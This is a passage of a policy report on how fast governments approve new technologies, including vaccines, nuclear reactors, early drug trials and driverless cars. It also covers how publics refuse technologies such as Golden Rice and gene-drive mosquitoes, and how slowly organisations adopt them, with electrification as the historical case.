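Even the large trials were too small to catch very rare harms. The FDA authorised a third vaccine, from Johnson & Johnson, in February 2021. By mid-April, doctors had found six cases of a dangerous blood clot among nearly 7 million recipients. The FDA paused use of the vaccine for ten days, then restricted it in May 2022. A trial of 44,000 people could not have found a harm this rare, so ordinary approval would have missed it too.

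In surveys across the 50 states, the share of adults with a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals fell from about 72 per cent in April 2020 to 40 per cent in January 2024. It is hard to say how much of this came from the speed of the vaccines. Vaccine mandates, school closures, party politics and overstated claims about the vaccines all played a part. The trials had measured whether vaccinated people fell ill, but some officials spoke as if the trials had also shown that vaccinated people could not pass the virus on.

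By 2025 the government had turned against the mRNA technology it had paid to speed up. In August the health department, under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that it was ending 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Kennedy said the vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections, and many vaccine researchers answered that they protect well against severe illness. In May the FDA had also said it would want new randomised trials before approving COVID-19 boosters for healthy people under 65. Until then, it had accepted evidence that a booster produced antibodies.

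### Eighteen months for a reactor licence

The American nuclear industry faced no comparable emergency in May 2025, when President Trump signed an order on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent agency that licenses commercial reactors. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) cited dependence on foreign technology, regulatory barriers and support for the domestic industry as reasons for the order. The order set an 18-month deadline for deciding on licences to build and operate reactors, and gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its rules.

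Faster licensing shortens only part of the time it takes to complete a reactor. The owners of Vogtle in Georgia, the most recent large plant to open, applied for a licence in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. The first of the two new reactors entered commercial service in July 2023. An 18-month review would have saved about two and a half years out of more than 15, making the project about 1.2 times as fast. Regulation also accounted for some of the long construction period, because builders had to get design changes approved, but much of it was due to problems with the building work itself.

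The NRC has kept to its new deadlines so far. In September 2026 it gave the Tennessee Valley Authority a permit to build a 300-megawatt reactor at Clinch River. Newsroom America's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026) puts the review at 14 months, four months ahead of schedule, though the site already had an early permit from 2019. In November the NRC approved construction of Long Mott, a plant with four small gas-cooled reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas, on an 18-month schedule. This was the year's third construction permit for an advanced reactor (NRC, 2026).

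Neither Clinch River nor Long Mott may run yet, because each needs a separate operating licence. Dow has not yet decided whether to build Long Mott. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that the company expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027 and that the plant could start up in the early 2030s. If the NRC had issued the permit a year sooner, Dow would still have had to finish the design, find suppliers and decide whether it could afford the plant.

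Most of the rules the NRC finished in autumn 2026 concern procedure. Contested hearings used to take years and began only after staff had completed their technical review. Under the new rule, they start as soon as the NRC accepts that there is an issue to contest, and most should finish in about a year. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule* (2026) notes that the standards for getting a licence stay the same. Another rule limits the work of the NRC's independent advisory committee to new designs and issues that matter for safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role*, 2026).

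Changes to the substance of the rules have moved more slowly. In July the NRC proposed dropping the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable" (Nuclear News, *The deadline arrives*, 2026). The broad overhaul of reactor licensing was still a proposal in September, about ten weeks before the deadline (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026).

### Test reactors outside the usual regulator

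A second order, signed the same day, let some companies build test reactors under the Energy Department's authority instead of the NRC's. It set a goal of three reactors reaching criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026.

Four reactors made it. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that the fourth, built by Aalo Atomics in Idaho, went from breaking ground to a chain reaction in eight months. *US test reactors achieve milestones* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that a fifth, from Oklo, followed by early August. This is impressively fast for new designs, but criticality can be a modest milestone. Aalo's reactor and the first of the four, from Antares Nuclear, were both tested at zero power, meaning the chain reaction gave off almost no energy. Patel (2026), in *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality*, quotes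 the director of the Idaho laboratory that hosted Antares: "This is not electricity generation." Antares hopes to supply its first defence and space customers in 2028.

The programme reduced oversight as well as paperwork. Michigan Public (2025) carried a report that the NRC would be consulted but would not directly oversee the test reactors. The Energy Department also rewrote its safety and security directives without telling the public. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* (2026) objected that the department had cut hundreds of pages of detailed requirements and left much to the companies' discretion. Some review remained. Antares, for example, needed the department to approve a preliminary safety analysis before it could go ahead.

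The safety objection to zero-power tests is fairly weak. A reactor that produces almost no energy builds up very little radioactive material, so even a bad accident would release little. The objection is stronger when a company uses the test to support a commercial licence, which a rule completed in October 2026 allows. NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, argued that the law does not let the NRC skip safety reviews of civilian plants just because the military has used the same design. The NRC replies that applicants must still meet every requirement and identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, as Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) explains. That is reasonable on paper, but it depends on reviewers being free to find the evidence insufficient, and a few weeks at zero power provide little evidence of how fuel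 and metal will behave after years of heat.

There is reason to doubt that freedom. Trump fired NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025, after Hanson had defended the agency's independence. According to ProPublica, an official named Cohen, who later became the Energy Department's chief counsel for nuclear policy, told a meeting in Idaho: "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do." ProPublica also counted 443 people leaving the NRC and 57 joining it between January 2025 and February 2026. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, maintains that its reviews are still rigorous. The early permits don't show whether he is right, because the speed of a review doesn't indicate its quality and plants that haven't been built have no safety record.

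Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and created the NRC because it thought one body should not both promote and regulate nuclear power. The pilot programme partly reverses this for test reactors, since the Energy Department both authorises and promotes them. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) accepts the aim of faster licensing but warns that reform must not damage public confidence in independent oversight. An accident at one badly reviewed reactor could set back the whole industry.

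### The contest for first human trials

Early drug trials are a purer case of rivalry. China overtook the United States in its share of the world's phase 1 trials in 2021, and in 2024 it registered 39 per cent of all clinical trials. Australia attracts companies by letting trials begin within 70 days of the final plan. The US Department of Health and Human Services responded in June 2026 with reforms, which its *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) presents as a defence of American leadership.

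By the plan's own figures, the FDA's formal review is a small part of the delay. The review takes 30 days, which is comparable to the wait in China and Australia. An average of 380 days pass between a company's request for a preliminary meeting and its application, though companies spend some of that time on necessary animal tests and manufacturing. Ethics review and contracts with hospitals can then add as much as 13 months before the first patient enrols.

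HHS wants to shorten both periods. The FDA is telling companies which data it does not need for a small early trial, such as proof that a drug stays stable for much longer than the trial will last. It is also considering a rule that would have one ethics board review a trial for all its hospitals. Today each hospital may review the same document separately.

The most novel part is a pilot programme that the FDA (2026) launched on 15 September. Each company works with a qualified research institution, such as an academic medical centre, which helps prepare the application. The FDA comments on the animal, manufacturing and clinical sections as each is ready. Wicks (2026), in *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus*, points out that the 30-day review and the safety standard remain. Starting ethics review and hospital contracts while the FDA is still reviewing the application may save the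 most time.

The pilot has not saved any time so far. Companies could apply until 30 October, and the first trial applications were expected in 2027, according to BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026). The FDA believes its changes to early requirements could save 6 to 12 months, which would make the current 15.6-year process for a new medicine between 1.03 and 1.07 times as fast. HHS's estimate for the whole plan is much larger. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026) reports that HHS thinks the plan could halve the time American trials take. If that applied to all 9.2 years of trials, the total would fall to 11 years. If laboratory work were also instant, it would fall to about 6. The pilot would not come close to halving trial times, because it covers only the period before the first trial starts.

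### Whose delays are they?

Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of the AI trial company QuantHealth, told PharmaVoice that the worst delays are "self-inflicted by the industry" through poor trial design. For example, companies can argue for so long about which patients to admit that they lose whatever time the FDA's reforms would have saved. QuantHealth sells help with trial design, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but HHS partly agrees, citing a finding that 45 per cent of changes to trial plans were at least somewhat avoidable.

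The law firm Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) instead attributes the gap with China and Australia to the regulatory process, and argues that using AI to make the existing process more efficient cannot close the gap. This is hard to reconcile with the FDA's 30-day review unless "process" includes everything companies do in anticipation of that review.

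Counting only the days an application spends at the FDA probably understates how much delay comes from regulation, because companies also run extra studies before they apply. HHS admits that the FDA has never clearly said what it needs before a first trial, and a company that submits too little may have its trial put on hold. Karim Mikhail, who heads the FDA's centre for biological medicines, gives the same explanation for the extra studies in *America Must Address Early Clinical Development*. Companies choose to run these studies, but they would choose differently if they knew what the FDA would accept.

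Drug industry lobby groups worry that the pilot could make matters worse. Eglovitch (2026), in *Pharmaceutical groups raise questions about FDA's expedited IND pilot*, reports that one group warned FDA staff might have to check both the application and the outside institution's opinion of it, and another feared that large companies with existing partners would benefit most.

### Do governments need an emergency?

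All three cases involve an emergency or a foreign rival, but rules loosened in every one, so they can't show how often such pressure fails. They also leave out added funding and slower reforms, which can evidently achieve some of the same speedup without an emergency. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, and review times roughly halved over the following decade. X-energy, which designed the Long Mott reactors, partly credits its early permit to reforms that Congress ordered over the previous six years.

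An emergency can get many people to hurry at once. In 2020 the government, companies, hospitals and volunteers all wanted the same few products. It is hard to spread that attention across many products. Warp Speed backed about half a dozen vaccines, and the Energy Department chose 11 reactor projects. The FDA's priority vouchers are meant to cut its final review from 10–12 months to one or two. About a year after the programme began, they had produced seven approvals, according to BioSpace's *HHS debuts unprecedented initiative to restore American leadership in clinical trials*. If superintelligence produced thousands of promising drugs, a government could not treat every one as an emergency. It would have to change the ordinary rules or greatly expand the capacity to apply them.

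### How well does the demand for evidence hold up?

Evidence standards held up fairly well in these cases, but there are exceptions. In March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for COVID-19 patients on very thin evidence. Russia registered a COVID-19 vaccine in August 2020 before its large trial had begun, and China gave vaccines to soldiers and some workers while trials were still under way. Operation TrialBlazer would also slightly reduce the evidence required. It would drop some animal tests, and new draft guidance explains how one good trial plus supporting evidence can be enough to approve many drugs, where the FDA traditionally expected two trials.

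Companies have their own reasons to keep standards high, since an approval is worth less if doctors and patients don't trust it. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that usually wants lighter regulation, asked for faster trials in July 2026 but opposed lowering evidence standards in exchange (Delaney, 2026, *How FDA Can Speed Drug Innovation Without Cutting Corners*). Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan* (2026) reported that Richard Pazdur, a former head of the FDA's drug centre, criticised the voucher programme for aiming at speed rather than efficiency.

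### Can a loosened rule tighten again?

Governments can also reverse a fast approval or tighten the rules, sometimes within weeks. The FDA withdrew its authorisation of hydroxychloroquine after 11 weeks, when trials showed no benefit. In April 1955 the US government licensed the first polio vaccine within hours of seeing the trial results. Some batches from one maker, Cutter Laboratories, contained live virus, which paralysed many children and killed ten people. The government halted all polio vaccination in early May, and makers had to pass stricter tests before it resumed. Nuclear regulation also tightened sharply after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

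By contrast, the retreat from mRNA vaccines happened because a new government held different views. No sudden disaster preceded it, and hundreds of millions of people had already received the vaccines. For a company deciding whether to invest in a technology, a change of government is therefore a risk even if the product works.

Some of this loosening is easier to reverse than the rest. The FDA can end its pilot, and a new president can cancel an executive order in a day. Changing the NRC's finished rules would take another round of rulemaking, and NRC policy generally requires the agency to justify the cost of new requirements for existing plants, unless adequate safety depends on them. A reactor licensed in a lax period could therefore run for decades under terms that a later NRC would not have accepted. A later government that wants stricter reviews will also need experienced reviewers,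 and training replacements will take much longer than the departures did.

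## Can the public refuse a useful technology for long?

The public can keep a useful technology out of one country for decades, but it has rarely kept one out of the whole world. Refusals also tend to be narrower than they seem. A country may ban farmers from growing a crop but keep importing it, or block one genetically modified rice and approve another. A ten-year refusal can still lead to deaths. Faster licensing wouldn't prevent such refusals, because voters and judges can stop a product that regulators have already approved.

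### Three kinds of refusal

People can refuse a technology individually, like a passenger who picks a taxi with a driver over a driverless one, or collectively, through a referendum or a town council's vote against a permit. They can also refuse through the courts, where even a small group can prevail over a majority if it persuades the judges that an approval broke the law or violated a constitutional right.

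### Golden Rice

Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer genetically engineered Golden Rice to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds children and makes them more likely to die of infections such as measles. The inventors had a prototype in 1999. They donated the technology so that poor farmers could grow the rice and save its seed at no extra cost.

In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow Golden Rice. *Pilot deployment of beta carotene-enriched rice (Golden Rice) in the Philippines* (Zagado, Romero and colleagues, 2026) reports that plantings grew from 38 hectares in the 2022 wet season to 117 hectares a year later. The rice reached 1,305 households, against a long-term target of a million. Of 694 households surveyed, 97 per cent wanted to make it part of their diet. These families clearly weren't refusing to eat it, but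 the rice's developers ran the survey and had given them free rice, so demand in shops may well be weaker.

In April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the crop's growing permit. Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of farmers, scientists and campaign groups, had asked for a writ of kalikasan, a legal remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. Kershen (2025), in *Agricultural biotechnology in the courts*, quotes the judges' main reasons. They found that regulators had no working system for monitoring the crop, and they gave the benefit of the doubt to the public's right to a "balanced and healthful ecology". The ban lasts until the agencies submit proof of safety and legal compliance, so in principle the government could end it by monitoring the crop properly.

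PhilRice, the government institute that developed the Philippine varieties, appealed to the Supreme Court. Kershen thought in May 2025 that the ruling was on hold during the appeal. But Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025), which draws on a December 2025 US government report, describes the ruling as still in effect. In May 2026 Zagado and colleagues still named the case as an obstacle to wider planting.

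The Philippines has not turned against genetic modification in general. Its farmers grow modified maize on 741,000 hectares. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that in April 2026 regulators approved another modified rice from PhilRice, with extra iron and zinc. MASIPAG wants that approval suspended too. According to Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026), the group argues that malnutrition comes from poverty and low wages, and that corporate seed could trap small farmers in debt. The debt argument doesn't fit Golden Rice well, since farmers may save the seed. Poverty and low wages do cause malnutrition, but that is a weak reason to forbid a more nutritious rice in the meantime.

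### What did the delay cost?

The best-known estimate comes from Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*. They calculated that India lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because Golden Rice was delayed. They also calculated that, for waiting to make sense, the government must have valued the drawbacks of Golden Rice at $199 million a year or more. They took this figure as a measure of the opposition's power.

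This depends on when Golden Rice would have been ready, which Wesseler and Zilberman assumed was 2002. In *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2020), anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and rice researcher Dominic Glover call that date "silly". They point out that as late as 2017 the International Rice Research Institute said it still had to breed the trait into suitable varieties and show that the rice improved people's vitamin A levels. They also interviewed more than 115 Philippine rice farmers and concluded that growers might have to be paid to plant it.

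*Golden Rice* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2016) replied to critics that regulation had itself slowed the breeding. Regulators approve each "event" separately, an event being one insertion of the new genes at one place in the plant's DNA. Testing several events at once would have been very expensive under those rules, so developers worked on one at a time, and a poor choice delayed them by years.

A 2002 launch looks too early for Golden Rice. It would have used the first version, which had about 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, less than half the 3.45 to 5.45 micrograms of carotenoids that recent Philippine harvests have averaged. At those recent levels, the rice supplies at least 30 per cent of a young child's average vitamin A requirement.

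Reason's *Over 100,000 Kids Have Died Due to Greenpeace Blocking Genetically Enhanced Rice* (2026) publicised a newer, larger estimate by Abi Olvera that delay had killed about 106,000 children and blinded at least 210,000 more. For that to be right, the rice would have had to prevent about 5,300 deaths a year for twenty years, nearly a third of the roughly 17,000 total deaths from vitamin A deficiency that the Global Burden of Disease study estimated for 2021. Deaths were higher in earlier years, which makes the estimate easier to believe for those years. But many deficient children live in parts of Africa where rice isn't the main food, and the developers' own plan doesn't reach 10 per cent of Philippine production until 2030.

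It is also unclear how much of the delay campaigners caused. Stone and Glover found little evidence that activists were responsible, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*. They also note that the Philippines halved its childhood deficiency rate with ordinary nutrition programmes. Zagado and colleagues reply, in effect, that progress has since stalled, with about 2 million Filipino children under five still deficient. Only the delay since April 2024 clearly comes from a refusal, and by then farmers were already growing the rice.

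### Who can consent to a mosquito?

A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half. It can therefore spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it. Researchers hope to use gene drives to shrink the populations of mosquitoes that transmit malaria.

The non-profit Target Malaria had worked towards using gene drives against malaria in Burkina Faso since 2012, starting with modified mosquitoes that carried no gene drive. In July 2025 two national agencies authorised a small release of males whose offspring would be almost all male, and the villages involved agreed. On 11 August researchers released about 16,000 of them in the village of Souroukoudingan (Kupferschmidt, 2025, *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria*). A week later the authorities ordered the team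 to stop and sealed its facilities. On 22 August the research ministry ended the project.

Nakkazi (2025) reported in *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa's malaria research* that the halt had also disrupted the plans of scientists in Uganda. The government had stopped an early step towards a technology that might prove useful, but nobody yet knows how much malaria a gene drive would prevent. The harm from refusing it is therefore much harder to estimate than for Golden Rice.

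Individual consent works badly for mosquito releases, because a person who objects can't keep the mosquitoes out of their garden. If everyone had to consent, one villager could stop a release that all the others wanted. Most guidance therefore calls for the community to decide. But the *Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research* found that researchers often have no specific guidance on who should make that decision or how.

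Researchers in Vietnam wanted to release mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that makes them worse at spreading dengue. According to *Environmental factors influence the local establishment of Wolbachia in Aedes aegypti mosquitoes*, they asked a sample of 370 households for written consent, held ten public meetings and then sought approval from the local authority. All 370 households agreed, as did everyone at the meetings. Support may really have been unanimous, but some people may not have wanted to object in front of their neighbours and officials.

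Critics had questioned the consent in Burkina Faso long before the halt. Moloo (2018) argued that Target Malaria was not meeting an international standard of "free, prior, and informed consent" from people who might be affected. That standard would be harder to meet with an actual gene drive, because the mosquitoes could cross borders and no village can consent for a neighboring country. The case for community consent is still strong, because people who have to live with a release should have a say in it. In 2025, though, the national government overruled the villages that had agreed.

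### How many safe miles are enough?

The debate over driverless cars is about evidence as well as consent. No test track can reproduce everything that happens on a road, so the most convincing evidence is a long record of real driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how long that record must be.

American roads at the time had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a driverless fleet has the same death rate, r, and that deaths happen independently. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is then e^(−rn). This falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3, so n is 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. Driving that far without a death would show, at 95 per cent confidence, that a fleet's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would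 take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

One death during testing raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles. Miles driven by last year's software are also weaker evidence about this year's version.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so injury rates can be compared sooner. By September 2025 Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo estimates that its cars had about 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and about 80 per cent fewer causing any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it must report crashes to a federal agency that publishes them, so outsiders can check much of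 the count.

Waymo's 127 million miles are still too few to compare its cars' death rate with that of human drivers. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a one-in-four chance of driving that far without a death. Two people had died in crashes involving Waymo's cars by then, though other road users appear to have caused both crashes.

These miles can only be driven on public roads, so some government has to allow the driving before the evidence is complete. Arizona and California did so early, and more cautious governments can now use the results. Permission in one place therefore makes it harder for other places to keep refusing, at least if the technology works.

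### Cities, states and Cruise

In August 2023 California let Waymo and its rival Cruise, owned by General Motors, run paid driverless taxis in San Francisco around the clock. City officials objected that stalled cars had got in the way of fire engines, but the decision belonged to the state. That October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which ran over her and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, partly because it concluded that Cruise had misrepresented what happened. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition.

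Waymo kept its permits and expanded, opening to the public in Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and in Miami in January 2026. Texas has barred its cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017, so Austin could not have refused the service.

Resistance has lasted longer in the north-east. In August 2025 New York City let Waymo test up to eight cars, each with a trained specialist behind the wheel. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow commercial services elsewhere in the state, but dropped the plan a month later because legislators did not support it. Boston councillors have proposed requiring a human safety operator in every driverless car, an idea popular with the Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers. In practice that requirement would block driverless taxis, since much of their commercial advantage comes from not having to pay someone to be in the car.

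### Data centres

Residents have more power over data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, because each one needs land, a lot of electricity and usually a local permit. Neighbours complain of noise, water use and rising electricity bills, while most of the people who use the AI live elsewhere. Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition, counted $64 billion worth of American projects that opponents helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Only $18 billion of that was blocked outright, and the rest was delayed. Data Center Watch counted another $98 billion blocked or delayed in the following three months.

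A blocked project may survive in another form. In August 2025 Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large data centre development, which would have given it access to city water. The developer redesigned the cooling to use much less water and continued under the county's authority. A statewide ban would be harder to avoid. Maine's legislature passed a temporary ban on large data centres in April 2026, but the governor vetoed it.

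Unlike the other refusals, opposition to data centres restricts the computing power that AI research needs. If it spread widely enough, it could slow the discoveries as well as their use.

### When refusal lasts

Two writers on AI policy have collected cases of technologies that people chose not to pursue. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists human cloning, genetic engineering of people and geoengineering, among others. It also includes vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators prevented human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s. Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that states have held back from strategically attractive technologies more often than people assume. These examples and the cases above suggest four conditions that help a refusal last.

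A country can more easily go without a technology when it has a substitute. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent against opening a nuclear power station that was already built, and it has never run. Austria had plenty of hydroelectric power and could buy electricity from its neighbours. Burkina Faso also has other ways to fight malaria. TechNet-21's *Burkina Faso records an exceptional 32% decline in malaria cases in 2025* reports that the health minister credited mosquito nets, preventive drugs and vaccination, among other things. If superintelligence found five ways to prevent a disease, a country that disliked one could use another. Refusing one would then do less harm, but the refusal might also last longer.

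Refusal is also easier for people who would gain little from the technology. Europeans who oppose modified crops are mostly not farmers, and they can afford a varied diet. The European Union grows almost no such crops, but it has accepted imports where the benefit was large, in cheap animal feed. Kershen counts more than seventy modified crops that it has authorised for import as food or feed, and its livestock farmers depend on them.

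People react more strongly to a vivid harm than to a larger one they are used to. Crashes involving human drivers kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States, yet people still accept human driving. Cruise lost its permits after its driverless car badly injured one woman, although the state also acted because the company had not been candid.

The fourth condition is that few people have to agree on the refusal. Inside one country, a technology often needs approval from everyone with the power to stop it. If five bodies must approve it and each has a 90 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all five approve is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance that it is blocked. To keep it out of the whole world, every country able to use it has to refuse. If 20 countries each had a 41 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all of them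 refused would be about one in 50 million. Countries copy one another, so the real chance of a worldwide refusal is much higher, but blocking a technology everywhere is still far harder than blocking it in one place.

### Is refusal usually local and temporary?

Most of the refusals in these cases have been local, and many have ended.

| Refusal | Began | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| United States: civil supersonic flight over land | 1973 | President ordered its repeal in 2025 |
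| Austria: nuclear power | 1978 | Still in force |
| Kenya: growing and importing modified crops | 2012 | Cabinet lifted the ban in 2022 |
| New Zealand: gene-edited plants without full approval | 2014 | Reform bill before parliament in May 2025 |
| Philippines: modified crops in general | December 2015 | Supreme Court reversed itself in July 2016 |
| Philippines: Golden Rice | April 2024 | In force in December 2025, under appeal |

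The Philippine Supreme Court reversed its decision in 2016 after only about seven months (USDA, *Philippine Supreme Court Reverses Decision*, 2016). Sweden voted in 1980 to phase out nuclear power, but its parliament changed course in 2010 and several reactors are still running. Kershen, who favours modified crops, wrote in 2025 that Europe's deadlock over them had no foreseeable end. That December, EU negotiators reached a provisional deal to exempt many gene-edited plants from the strictest rules.

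But a temporary refusal can last for years. Kenya's ban lasted almost ten, and opponents then went to court to restore it. In Ghana, campaigners spent nine years suing to stop a modified cowpea. They lost in 2024, but the crop had still not reached farmers by then. Eventual approval does not help a child who goes blind from vitamin A deficiency during the delay.

It is hard to say how often refusals last, because the known cases aren't a random sample. Lists of abandoned technologies leave out the ones that people resisted at first and then accepted, such as in vitro fertilisation, which makes refusal look more durable than it is. They may also include technologies that failed for other reasons. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, burned so much fuel that it might have struggled even if Americans had accepted its flights over land. Grace raises a similar doubt about biological and chemical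 weapons, which armies may have given up partly because they weren't very useful.

Historians can also undercount refusals, because if people reject an idea early enough, nobody builds it and little evidence remains. New Zealand's plant breeders seem to have stopped applying to grow gene-edited plants after the 2014 ruling, so there is no list of refused crops. A fairer test would follow every technology that met serious opposition when it first appeared, including those whose opponents soon gave up.

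## How fast do organisations take up what is already allowed?

Organisations often start using a permitted technology within a few years, but they have usually taken decades to reorganise around it, and much of the gain comes from reorganising. American factories could buy electric motors from the 1880s, yet their productivity didn't surge until the 1920s. AI is spreading faster. By mid-2026 about 62 per cent of American adults under 65 used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, though it assisted only about 6 per cent of working hours. Superintelligence could shorten the delay a great deal where AI can do a whole job by itself, but would help less where somebody has to replace buildings and machines.

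### The argument that people set the pace

The best-known argument that uptake will be slow is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI methods, AI applications and adoption move at different speeds. A laboratory may improve a method, such as a language model, in months, but products and working habits take longer to change. Narayanan and Kapoor think benefits and harms come mainly from use, so they expect the economic effects to take decades, however fast methods improve.

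Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from about 50 kinds of software that predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most use simple, decades-old statistical formulas. They found none that used transformers, the design behind modern language models. They attribute this largely to safety, because it is harder to foresee how a complicated model will fail.

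Their main example of such a failure is a program meant to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in tests by its maker, the hospital software company Epic, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so a prescription is an excellent sign of sepsis in old records but comes too late to be useful as an early warning.

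The sepsis program shows that a tool can pass its tests and still fail in use, which is a good reason for hospitals to be careful. It is weaker evidence that they are slow to adopt new tools, because they had already installed the program when its faults were discovered.

In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues restated the position. The 2025 essay had rejected scenarios of sudden, rapid AI progress and called superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent. Kapoor and colleagues now expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still expect people and organisations to set the pace, but they criticise some sources of delay, such as resistance to driverless cars, which they consider safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI.

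### Forty years for the electric motor

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David made famous. Electric motors were driving factory machines by the early 1880s. Yet in 1900 they supplied less than 5 per cent of mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) puts electricity's share of factory power at just over half in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929.

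A steam-powered factory had one large engine turning long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. At first, owners who bought electric motors mostly kept the shafts and used each motor to turn one section of them, which gained them little. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, on one floor of a lighter building, and alter one department without stopping the others. Manufacturing output relative to the labour and capital used grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades before 1919, and by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929.

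David and Wright attribute the slow start of factory electrification largely to money. Most existing factories still worked, and replacing them didn't pay. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, when large regional power companies took over from small local plants, partly because those companies had largely escaped regulation by town governments. Then wages jumped after mass immigration from Europe ended, and investment conditions in the 1920s favoured new plants. Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* found a similar obstacle in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, where manufacturers' earlier investments in old technology kept them from taking full advantage of electricity.

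So not all of the forty years can be counted as a social limit. Many owners had nothing against electricity, and even if all of them had been enthusiastic, they would still have needed new buildings. A superintelligence in 1885 might have worked out the single-storey layout immediately and saved years of trial and error. But the owners would still have had working steam-powered factories, and power would still have been expensive.

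Suppose such an owner has an old factory that costs $10 million a year to run, and a new one would cost $40 million to build and $7 million a year to run. If the new factory will stay competitive for 20 years, its building cost comes to $2 million a year, ignoring interest. The total is $9 million a year, so the owner should replace the old factory. But if discoveries come so fast that the new factory will be obsolete in five years, the building cost is $8 million a year and the total is $15 million. The owner should then wait, unless the new factory would cost less than $2 million a year to run. Faster discovery therefore gives owners a stronger reason to replace what they have, but also a reason to delay.

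Computers followed a similar course. David (2000) argued in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that a technology with uses throughout the economy needs new equipment, skills, forms of organisation and laws, which usually take decades to put in place. Owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price, partly because staff had to learn to use it.

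### Are the delays getting shorter?

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. The lags varied widely. In a 2008 version of the paper, the average was 47 years, the median was 35 and the standard deviation was 39. Newer technologies had shorter lags, by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later they were invented.

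Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), economists at the United Nations' World Intellectual Property Organization, extended this work to 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* They put the average lag at 41 years. The table shows some of their results.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
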